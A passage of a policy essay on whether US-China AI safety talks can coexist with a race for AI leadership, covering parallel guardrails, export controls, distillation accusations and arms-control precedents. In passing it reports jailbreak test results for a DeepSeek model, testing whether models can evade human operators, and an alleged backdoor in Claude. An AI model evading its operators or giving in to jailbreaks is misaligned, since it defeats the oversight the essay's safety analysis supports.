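1. Some harms from AI would hurt both countries, whichever of them built the system.
2. Some measures make those harms less likely without changing which country is ahead.
3. Each government has its own reasons to take those measures, so neither has to offer the other anything in return.

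If all of these hold, guardrails are compatible with a race at full speed, though they might not be enough. Someone who thinks speed is itself the danger could accept the whole argument and still want both countries to slow down.

### Sheehan's parallel approach

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, calls his version "AI safety in parallel". In Sheehan (2026), *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, each country takes precautions because it believes its own security requires them, whatever the other does. Each country therefore makes the most important decisions at home, and talks between the two play a supporting role.

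Part of that role is to help each side get better at building AI safely. Sheehan points out that even leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, and he thinks improving at this matters far more than whether the two countries do the same things. American researchers have more experience testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its human operator. Chinese regulators have run a compulsory registration and testing system for four years, and Sheehan judges that it did not dramatically slow innovation. Each side could learn from the other, provided they exchange only techniques that improve safety much more than capability.

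The talks would also let each government learn what the other is doing. Sheehan argues that without this information, leaders will assume their rival has abandoned safety to move faster, and that this fear makes the race more dangerous. He wants each side to become confident that the other understands the risks, which does not require taking its word or trusting its intentions. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans can question them about it, and over a series of meetings it usually becomes clear whether they have thought hard about the problem.

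This seems right about the delegates, but they may not be the people who decide, given the gap between expertise and authority in both governments. Sheehan accepts that a well-informed delegation does not guarantee action, and treats what the delegation reveals as one source of data for predicting what the other government will do.

### An exchange instead of a negotiation

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, turn Sheehan's idea into a rule for the talks. If one government adopted a test, a safety procedure or a restraint, it would not require the other to do the same or give something up in return. Technical experts from the relevant agencies would meet often and compare how they assess a short list of risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. They would also discuss how to keep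 a model inside a safe environment, and might promise to contact each other between meetings about anything urgent.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep American chips and Chinese access to the strongest American models off the agenda. Sheehan agrees about chips. If Chinese officials offer more safety only in return for looser export controls, he thinks the Americans should walk away, because safety work done as a grudging concession won't last.

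An arrangement like this has the advantage of not depending on a deal that could collapse. If Washington tightens its chip rules, Beijing may cancel a meeting, but it has no reason to stop testing its own models, because it was not testing them for Washington's benefit.

### Do both countries face the same harms?

The premise about shared harm is the easiest to defend. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer, describes an individual who uses AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid. The harm to victims would be the same whether that person lived in China or the United States. The essay cites US government tests in which a DeepSeek model gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time when testers used standard methods of bypassing safety controls, compared with 8 percent for comparable American systems.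 Americans therefore have a direct interest in the safety of Chinese models.

China's interest in guardrails is just as selfish. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The report suggests that the Party probably worries less about Chinese laboratories, which it thinks it controls, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. Chinese researchers have also found reasons to worry at home. Knight and Singer report that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 models in 2025 and identified biological and chemical risks in most of them.

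Agreeing that a harm is shared does not ensure productive talks, though. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel asked 13 people to rate twelve possible topics for the talks by value and feasibility. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six were involved in unofficial expert talks on AI safety. Kimmel reports in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that both groups considered cooperation valuable. But the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The panel was small and Kimmel recruited it largely through personal contacts, so the exact scores are less informative than the fact that the people who had negotiated with Beijing were the more pessimistic group.

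Cyberattacks are the hardest area for agreement because, although both governments fear criminals armed with AI, each also suspects the other of attacking its networks. Asia Society considers cyber operations particularly sensitive for this reason and sees more promise in talks about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, since neither government wants knowledge of these weapons to spread to third parties.

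Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua researcher, starts from the same premise. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) hopes that a focus on risk could change the two countries from "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers". He told The Straits Times that an alert system would not require them to trust each other first, only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. Bessent, by contrast, has said that the Chinese want to talk because the United States is ahead. Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) distinguishes dialogue based on declared superiority from dialogue based on shared vulnerability. Sun's basis for talks looks sturdier, because the shared vulnerability would remain even if the United States lost its lead.

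### Can a safety measure leave the balance alone?

Knight and Singer compare AI to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers while following shared safety standards. They propose that the US and Chinese governments discuss how to run safety tests without revealing the results. The comparison shows that fierce competitors can share a safety baseline, but it applies less well to rivals who fear each other, because a safer Airbus aircraft is not a military threat to Boeing.

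*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes a simpler argument that guardrails need not slow the race. Dialogue and voluntary norms do not require anyone to hold back and risk that a competitor won't. The Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington was useful because it kept the two in contact during crises, and it required no arms control treaty.

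A phone line probably would not change the balance between the two countries. Exchanges about testing would affect it more, because the side that knows less learns more. Sheehan acknowledges that frontier safety research is newer in China, and Knight and Singer say China lacks the infrastructure the United States has for measuring catastrophic risks, so China would gain more at first. Advocates can answer that China would mostly gain safety, which benefits Americans too. But according to China-US Focus, officials on each side first ask whether a step would help the other side, and shared concerns rarely turn into cooperation.

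Carrying out the tests also takes time. Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers of the most capable models to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release, which matters in a race where leads are measured in months. The framework exempts open-weight models, according to the Center for American Progress, and those include most of the leading Chinese ones. So the American government accepted a possible delay for its own companies without asking Beijing for anything. This weakens the claim that safety measures don't slow developers down, but it is good evidence that a government will sometimes adopt them anyway.

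### Does anyone have to bargain?

MacCarthy and Schonander's best example of cooperation without a bargain is the 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Each government had adopted that policy because it thought it sensible, not in exchange for the other's promise, so the negotiators only had to settle when and how to announce it.

Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that even that simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. The Chinese were sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing with Washington would have put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. Both accounts can be true, because each country could keep humans in control without a bargain but needed one to issue a joint statement. An incident channel also needs both countries, since it only works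 if the other side answers.

There are also safeguards that self-interest alone will not produce. Suppose a safeguard costs a country $10 billion and prevents $6 billion of harm at home and $6 billion in the other country. Neither government would adopt it alone, but if both did, each would spend $10 billion and avoid $12 billion of harm. If the safeguard instead prevented $12 billion of harm at home, each government would adopt it regardless of what the other did. Sheehan's approach works for this second kind of safeguard. The first kind needs a reciprocal commitment, and he thinks binding commitments with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now. Something as destructive as an engineered pandemic would probably do enough harm at home to justify most precautions, but a model that mainly helps criminals attack foreign companies might not.

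Chinese writers also tend to attach conditions that American advocates leave out. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, like Sheehan, wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition. But Xiao thinks progress depends on a minimum of mutual confidence, and that it would help if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions right before a dialogue. The American move against rented computing power, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, was a restriction of this kind. Americans who defend the parallel approach would call that a separate subject, but for Xiao it helps determine whether technical experts can talk at all.

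### The dispute over red lines

Supporters of compatible guardrails disagree about how much the governments should try to settle. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis management mechanism in which Washington and Beijing define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this is too much to expect from the next phase of talks. They would consider red lines only after gradual confidence-building has restored some trust.

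Triolo's red lines would mostly govern conduct, such as what a government may attack or how far a military may let AI escalate a conflict. They would not cap the size or ability of a model. So the disagreement is about what is achievable, and either plan could be carried out without slowing the race.

Sun partly agrees with Triolo. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic but calls mutually acceptable red lines there "crucial". Xiao proposes a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI, along with protected categories of infrastructure. Kyle Chan of Brookings, interviewed in Hass and Chan, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, proposes nonbinding guidelines that include baseline restrictions on dangerous model behaviour. He is concerned about "safety arbitrage", in which attackers use one country's models when the other's refuse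 to help.

A 2015 agreement between the two countries gives reason for caution about rules that depend on a government's motives. Each side agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets with the intent of giving its companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A rule against a visible act, such as an attack on a hospital network, would avoid part of that problem, though someone would still have to work out who was responsible.

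### Should the talks cover open-weight models?

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Most leading Chinese developers release their models this way, while the strongest American models are closed. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the copies, and users can remove the model's safety controls.

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026) that open models are the best place to start. Researchers anywhere can download an open model and check whether it meets a standard, so neither government has to trust the other. Both governments also promote open models for economic reasons, and a disaster caused by one model could turn the public against all of them. Loke and Casper suggest a technical working group that could move on to shared standards for high-risk open models and perhaps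 eventually to red lines.

MacCarthy and Schonander would use the talks to discuss how to make open models more secure, but not to press China to restrict them. Beijing would see such pressure as a backdoor attempt to hold back its companies, and the United States doesn't restrict its own open models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has a similar worry. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she warned that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models as a security matter.

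On the day the Brookings article appeared, MacCarthy published a tougher proposal without Schonander, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy 2026). It would let cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face host a foreign open model only if the model had passed American safety certification. The two positions are formally consistent because the second is a domestic rule, not a demand made in the talks, but a Chinese developer shut out of those sites might see little difference.

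Beijing has its own reasons to raise the subject of access to AI models. Before the September talks, analysts cited in *US and China Set for September AI Talks Amid Security Tensions* expected China to ask whether Washington planned further restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Quartz (2026) reported that the United States was considering limits on American companies' use of those models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to their most capable ones. Leaving the subject out would therefore not keep it from affecting the talks.

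Loke and Casper are right that open models are unusually easy to check, but the check comes after release, when it is too late to prevent misuse of that model. Testing before release would require access to a company's private work, which is also what makes closed models hard to check. Their proposal would still help with the next model by showing developers the last one's flaws. Standards that kept strong models from being openly released would shift the balance between the two countries, because open release is central to China's strategy and the limit would hurt China more than the United States.

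### Would talks without commitments change anything?

Manoj Harjani, the AI governance researcher in Singapore, thinks the alert system would be easy to achieve but told The Straits Times that "in terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change". Sheehan and the others could agree, since they don't propose to slow the competition. A stronger objection is that without commitments, neither country will behave more safely either.

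Knight and Singer cite a precedent from gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that newborn twins carried genes he had secretly edited. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and the Chinese government, which had first hailed it, punished him. China then outlawed unauthorised editing of inherited genes and set up a national ethics committee, bringing many of its rules into line with Western ones "at least on paper". No treaty required these changes, but the government gave up very little by making them, because editing babies offered no obvious strategic advantage. The example shows that outside norms can influence Chinese regulation when the stakes are low, but it doesn't show that they can do so in AI.

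The other worry is that modest talks use up the political will for stronger steps. Kimmel describes how both governments may want to talk and do nothing, because a dialogue gives them something to announce, makes them look responsible, and can stall binding agreements. Consistent with this, Bessent called an unwritten military understanding one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

There is little evidence, however, that modest talks crowd out ambitious ones. Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term, so there may be little to crowd out. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss slowing frontier development, yet it lists an emergency line first among the results it hoped for from the September talks, followed by an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat". Advocates of stronger measures apparently see the modest ones as a step toward them.

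The case depends largely on what the talks are meant to lead to. The R Street Institute wants them to stop at dialogue and warns against binding commitments. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a possible bonus and admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly. He does not say what evidence would show that they needed to. The Center for American Progress's proposed definition could fill that gap by identifying in advance the kind of threat that should make both governments consider slowing down.

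## The case that guardrails depend on who is ahead: American and Chinese versions

Sheehan and the other advocates of parallel guardrails assume that two governments can work on safety without settling who is ahead. Critics in Washington and Beijing reject that assumption, largely because they think the balance of power determines what each government will agree to and whether it will keep its word. The American critics conclude that the United States should widen its lead before negotiating any limits. The Chinese critics conclude that Washington can't expect serious cooperation on safety while it tries to hold China back.

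### Narrow talks and maximum pressure

Chris McGuire makes the fullest American case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published shortly before the Beijing summit in May 2026. He led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, previously worked on arms control with Russia, and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). He accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist group used AI to build a biological weapon, and that preventing this will eventually require cooperation. But he doubts that the Chinese government will cooperate in good faith yet, because he thinks it worries more about falling further behind the United States than about what criminals might do with an AI model.

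McGuire cites the Geneva meeting, where by his account Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls while American experts tried to discuss shared risks. He also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Leaders who drew that lesson would see a limit on AI as a trap. McGuire adds that China never had a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and from which, in his view, both learned to take joint precautions. He isn't reassured by the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, since he thinks there is no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

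He sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude:

1. Loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope that it then keeps a safety agreement.
2. Hold narrow safety talks while tightening export controls as far as possible, so that the American lead grows.
3. Leave policy as it is and wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change Chinese priorities.

McGuire rejects the first option as a gamble on China's goodwill and the third as a gamble on a catastrophe. He expects the second to work because Chinese leaders who saw a wide and growing American lead would see American AI as a serious threat to their security. They would then want limits on it, even modest ones, and have little leverage over the terms. They would also be more likely to comply, since they would expect the more capable American models to detect cheating and Washington to retaliate.

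Like Sheehan, and like MacCarthy and Schonander at Brookings, McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks. The others propose an exchange of good practice, which requires no leverage because nobody is negotiating. McGuire, however, treats the talks as groundwork for a future arms control agreement, which he thinks requires a great deal of leverage.

Other Americans want the lead for a different purpose. Anthropic argued in May that democracies must stay ahead to shape the rules for AI. It also argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less. On this view, the lead gives American companies more time to test, whether or not China agrees to anything. The argument deserves some caution because the controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

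Paul Triolo replied that describing Chinese progress as the product of loopholes and illicit copying makes technical safety talks harder, according to the news site Domino Theory. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at CFR, disagrees with him more directly. He calls the export controls "an act of aggression" that failed to stop China from building powerful AI, and would consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact.

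### How far behind is China?

McGuire put China eight months behind the United States and estimated that much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. Other estimates broadly support the eight-month figure. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts the gap at six to seven months. Its author would add about two more, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that new restrictions could widen the gap to nine months.

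Chinese sources often describe the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind, the smallest difference on record. But on a different index that Tom's Hardware cited the following month, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese model 47. New American releases explain part of the change, but the choice of test probably matters at least as much, and neither result can be converted into months. Since McGuire's argument is about what Chinese leaders believe, the flattering 3 percent figure may matter more to it than a more accurate one would.

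His other figure is that China would produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Later estimates are similar or lower. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an Institute for Progress (IFP) calculation that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese-made memory. An earlier Council on Foreign Relations analysis, using deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, estimated 4 percent for 2026.

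Chinese companies have more computing power than China's own chip production provides, because they also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. McGuire wants to close these loopholes. According to the IFP estimate in ChinaTalk, the top American laboratories still have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which puts the Chinese laboratories at roughly 6 percent of the American level.

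McGuire does not derive his 18 to 24 months in his essay, but IFP's numbers allow a rough check. IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If controls limited China to what it can make itself, the American advantage would be 50-fold if that were 2 percent of the American amount and 100-fold if it were 1 percent, giving a lead of about 18 or 22 months. McGuire's range is therefore plausible, but it is close to what completely successful controls would produce.

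Complete success would also mean ending distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. IFP estimates that distillation helps Chinese laboratories catch up by about six and a half months. If it continued at that rate, the American lead would be about 12 to 15 months. Chinese companies would also keep the chips they already own, so the full effect would take years.

American policy has fallen short of maximum pressure. Washington approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee's count that Reuters reported in November, but Chinese buyers have taken few of the chips on offer.

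### R Street's warning against treaties

McGuire wants an agreement eventually, but the R Street Institute advises American negotiators to "talk, but don't sign anything", because a formal limit constrains whichever party is honest. Its first example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleship tonnage. The limits held for about a decade. When Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build freely, the other countries had planned their navies around rules Japan no longer accepted.

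The second example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, and South Africa and Iraq also cheated. R Street considers this the worse failure because the countries that complied did not see it coming. It expects AI to combine both problems, arguing that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage to count and that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that does not. In September, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, used the same argument against a slowdown. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

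Both precedents are weaker than R Street suggests. The naval treaty held Japan's battleship tonnage to three-fifths of the American or British allowance, so while it lasted it favoured the countries R Street describes as its victims. Japanese resentment of that ratio helped end the treaty. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, because his government thought they added little to American security. The United States therefore gave up almost nothing by complying, and the case doesn't show an honest country losing a race because it signed. R Street's warning about cheating is more serious for AI, because a limit would mean giving up far more.

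The Japanese case also suggests that unequal limits last only until the disadvantaged party feels strong enough to leave. Chinese officials and scholars have made a similar objection to American plans for AI.

### The Chinese version

In September, Chinese officials accused Dario Amodei of Anthropic of fearmongering. He had called for a global slowdown that would include cooperation with China, and for continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips. The officials reacted mainly to the restrictions. The state-run newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Chen Yixin, a top security official, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

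Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at a research firm that follows Chinese policy, argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the dangers of AI seriously. She says it does not accept, however, that China's own progress is the problem. That refusal would make it very hard for Beijing to sign anything that presents an American lead as a safety measure.

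Chinese commentators worry that talks would make the American lead permanent. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, argued in July that Washington wanted global rules that would lock other countries into lasting disadvantage, and that it would offer nothing on technology access or export controls, according to Asia Times. Bessent gave this suspicion some support in May when he said the United States would put American "best practices" and "values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes the remark and reads it as a bid to set the world's norms before anyone else can. It also points out that Bessent's proposed protocol covers terrorists and criminals but not the conduct of the two governments.

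The Fudan researchers call chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of whether each government is sincere about AI talks. Their position nearly mirrors McGuire's, since both treat export controls as the real subject and safety as something that follows from it. The researchers have a specific grievance about Nvidia's H200 chip. In May, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had approval to buy up to 75,000 each. But American rules give the US government a share of the revenue and require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which makes Chinese buyers fear tampering. Even so, the researchers expect technical consultations in stages and don't demand that Washington lift the controls at once.

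Other scholars ask for less. Xiao wants no new sanctions just before a meeting, and she asks governments to stop describing every AI development as part of a rivalry. She faults Washington for saying it wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing for asking for serious technical talks without publishing an agenda, which lets the Americans define the subject. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan describes a paradox in which the harder each country seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure it becomes. Her conditions for cooperation are mostly about reciprocity and who writes the rules.

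Chinese diplomats have been milder still. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, proposed a "race to the top" on safety in which the two countries would "check brakes before setting off". Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should go ahead and build up their dialogue. In public reports of their remarks, neither man made cooperation conditional on chips.

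The government does not seem to have insisted on that condition either. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not discussed at the May summit. Trump first said the subject had not come up, then said it had. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the silence partly to Beijing's growing confidence that it can supply itself. The Fudan researchers report that Chinese-made chips already made up more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments within China in 2025.

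This is awkward for McGuire, who says Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. If that were its aim, Beijing would presumably have raised chips at the summit and let Chinese companies buy the H200s on offer. He could answer that those companies did not need relief in May because they could rent better chips in Southeast Asia. In July he argued, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that China was becoming more dependent on American technology. His example was Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model, which the White House said Moonshot AI had trained on banned American chips in Thailand.

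### Accusations and restrictions during the talks

The American government more or less followed McGuire's advice in the second half of 2026, talking to China while tightening its policy. On 8 September, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). The agencies had evidence of the practice going back to at least late 2024. They described companies routing requests through several pathways and sharing bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers (Associated Press, 2026, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*). On the same day Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese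 "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

If the accusations are right, the scale is large. ChinaTalk describes one campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges with an American model and focused on software engineering. Legal specialists told the Wall Street Journal that distilling a closed model is probably not theft, since a model's output is unlikely to count as intellectual property, according to the Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*. The complaint that distillation breaks the terms of service is stronger. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but is not the main reason for their recent progress. His view fits poorly with IFP's estimate of six and a half months.

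The Chinese Foreign Ministry denied the charge on 9 September, credited China's progress to self-reliance and said the two countries should strengthen cooperation. The Commerce Ministry took a harsher tone the same day. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The American agencies had not announced any sanctions, although in July Bessent had raised the possibility of blacklisting Chinese companies.

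On 16 November, just before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on chips and rented computing power. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, the rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. It also requires a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already doing so have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until about mid-February 2027, to get approval. Some commercial recommendation systems and many shipments to American-owned companies are exempt.

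According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the Commerce Department acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Politico reported that Bessent had pushed the rule through. Bessent, the chief American negotiator on AI safety, was therefore also behind the most important restriction of the autumn. McGuire would probably approve of one person handling both dialogue and pressure.

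The two Chinese ministries sounded more alike this time. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the threat two days before the summit. Whether any specific retaliation followed is unclear. The conditional wording and the 90-day period both give Beijing room to wait.

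By July, Chinese authorities had told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that could expose them to American surveillance, according to MacCarthy. Xiao reports that Alibaba banned internal use of Claude after a national database listed an alleged backdoor in the product. She worries that these restrictions, together with American scrutiny of Chinese models and equipment, could undermine the dialogue.

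### Did the measures damage the talks?

The September accusation did not stop the talks. Twelve days later, Bessent met He Lifeng for consultations at which they set up the AI dialogue, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, which had just threatened countermeasures. Four days after that meeting, the presidents agreed on the incident channel. The American government had also accused Chinese companies of distillation in April, shortly before the Beijing summit that revived the dialogue. This suggests that both governments can tolerate a good deal of public hostility when they want to meet.

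The November rule may have done more damage, since there is still no public sign of the dialogue session that the two governments had promised for that month. The timing suggests the rule could have caused the delay, but there are more ordinary explanations, such as officials being busy with the summit. Neither government seems to have announced a date before the rule came out, so the dialogue may already have been behind schedule.

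Chen Xia predicted in July that Washington's containment policy would become more obvious after the November midterm elections, and the rule came about two weeks after them. The timing fits the prediction, but the elections may have had little to do with the rule, since the Commerce Department was also under pressure over chip smuggling after a scandal at Nvidia.

Whether the leaders meet is a weak measure of damage. An incident channel can operate between hostile governments because it requires them only to pass on facts. Comparing methods for testing models depends more on experts being willing to speak freely. Xiao says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that they need to be able to take part without fearing trouble over later travel or exchanges. Restrictions and accusations could do most of their harm to these expert exchanges, where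 it would be hard to see. If so, the American approach of late 2026 is compatible with an incident channel but less so with comparing testing methods.

### Does a wider lead bring agreement?

McGuire's claim that a larger lead would make China readier to negotiate rests partly on history. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September, he argues that rivals have signed strategic arms agreements either when they were roughly equal or when one had concluded that it could not win. He finds no case in which the leader gave up its overall advantage, or in which the trailing country accepted limits on catching up while it still thought it could catch up.

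| Agreement | Who was ahead | Result | Effect on the trailing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, which alone had the bomb | Soviet Union refused | Would have stopped it from building a bomb |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States, with several times as many warheads | Agreed | Let it keep testing underground and building missiles |
| SALT I, 1972 | Neither by much | Agreed | Froze missile numbers after it had caught up |
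| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | United States in technology, Soviet Union in this class of missile | Agreed | Eliminated more than twice as many Soviet missiles as American ones |

The Baruch Plan is the hardest case for McGuire's argument to explain. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all atomic work that could lead to weapons, with inspections everywhere and no Security Council veto to protect violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was in place. It was then the only country with atomic bombs, so its lead could not have been larger, but the Soviet government still refused. The Soviets demanded that the Americans destroy their bombs first, and they tested their own in August 1949, using a design that closely followed an American one their spies had obtained.

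McGuire's reasonable reply is that Stalin expected to catch up and was right. His theory is about what the trailing government believes, so a wide gap helps only if it convinces that government it can't catch up. But that is much harder to achieve than a lead of 18 or 24 months. The Soviet Union was about four years behind in 1945 and did not give up. Chinese commentators regularly say that American controls will speed up China's self-sufficiency, and Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) says the structural advantages of the United States are shrinking faster than expected. These writers may be wrong about the chips, but it would still take something dramatic to convince them.

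The test ban supports McGuire less than the large American lead in warheads at the time suggests. He counts it among the agreements between equals, because both countries had already run many tests and collected the data they needed. It also did little to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. In his May essay he attributes the breakthrough of 1963 to the Cuban Missile Crisis nine months earlier, and says nuclear talks had produced nothing substantive before then. The United States was already ahead before the crisis, so by his own account fear made the difference. That is an argument for his third option, which he calls a gamble on disaster.

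China's nuclear record suggests that it accepts limits on weapons after it has acquired them. In 1963, when it had no bomb and was the country furthest behind, it denounced the test ban as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to protect their monopoly. It tested its first weapon in October 1964 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, when the treaty already recognised it as one of five nuclear powers.

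SALT I, the first agreement to limit the two superpowers' long-range missiles, also supports this argument. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed freezing both countries' strategic forces, which would have preserved American superiority, and Moscow refused. Moscow accepted a freeze in 1972, when it had more missiles but the United States could put more warheads on each one. Of the agreements McGuire lists, seven fit the pattern of parity and one, the INF Treaty, fits the pattern he wants to repeat.

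The INF Treaty shows that a superpower can accept a lopsided deal. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, because Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that his country could not afford to continue the arms race. But the treaty came 41 years after Baruch's proposal, under a new kind of Soviet leader and after long economic strain. China's economy is in much better condition than the Soviet Union's was in 1987. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, a similar change of mind would have to happen many times faster.

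McGuire's bargain requires the United States to accept modest limits on its own AI once China is ready to deal, but a country with a two-year lead might see little reason to. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be to feel able to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", and McGuire's 18 to 24 months is an estimate of the lead export controls could achieve, with no commitment to negotiate once it is reached. Qian suspects that the demand to get further ahead first could become a permanent argument against any restraint, since Americans kept worrying about China catching up through a year in which the measured gap stayed open.

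## The case that real safety requires both countries to slow down

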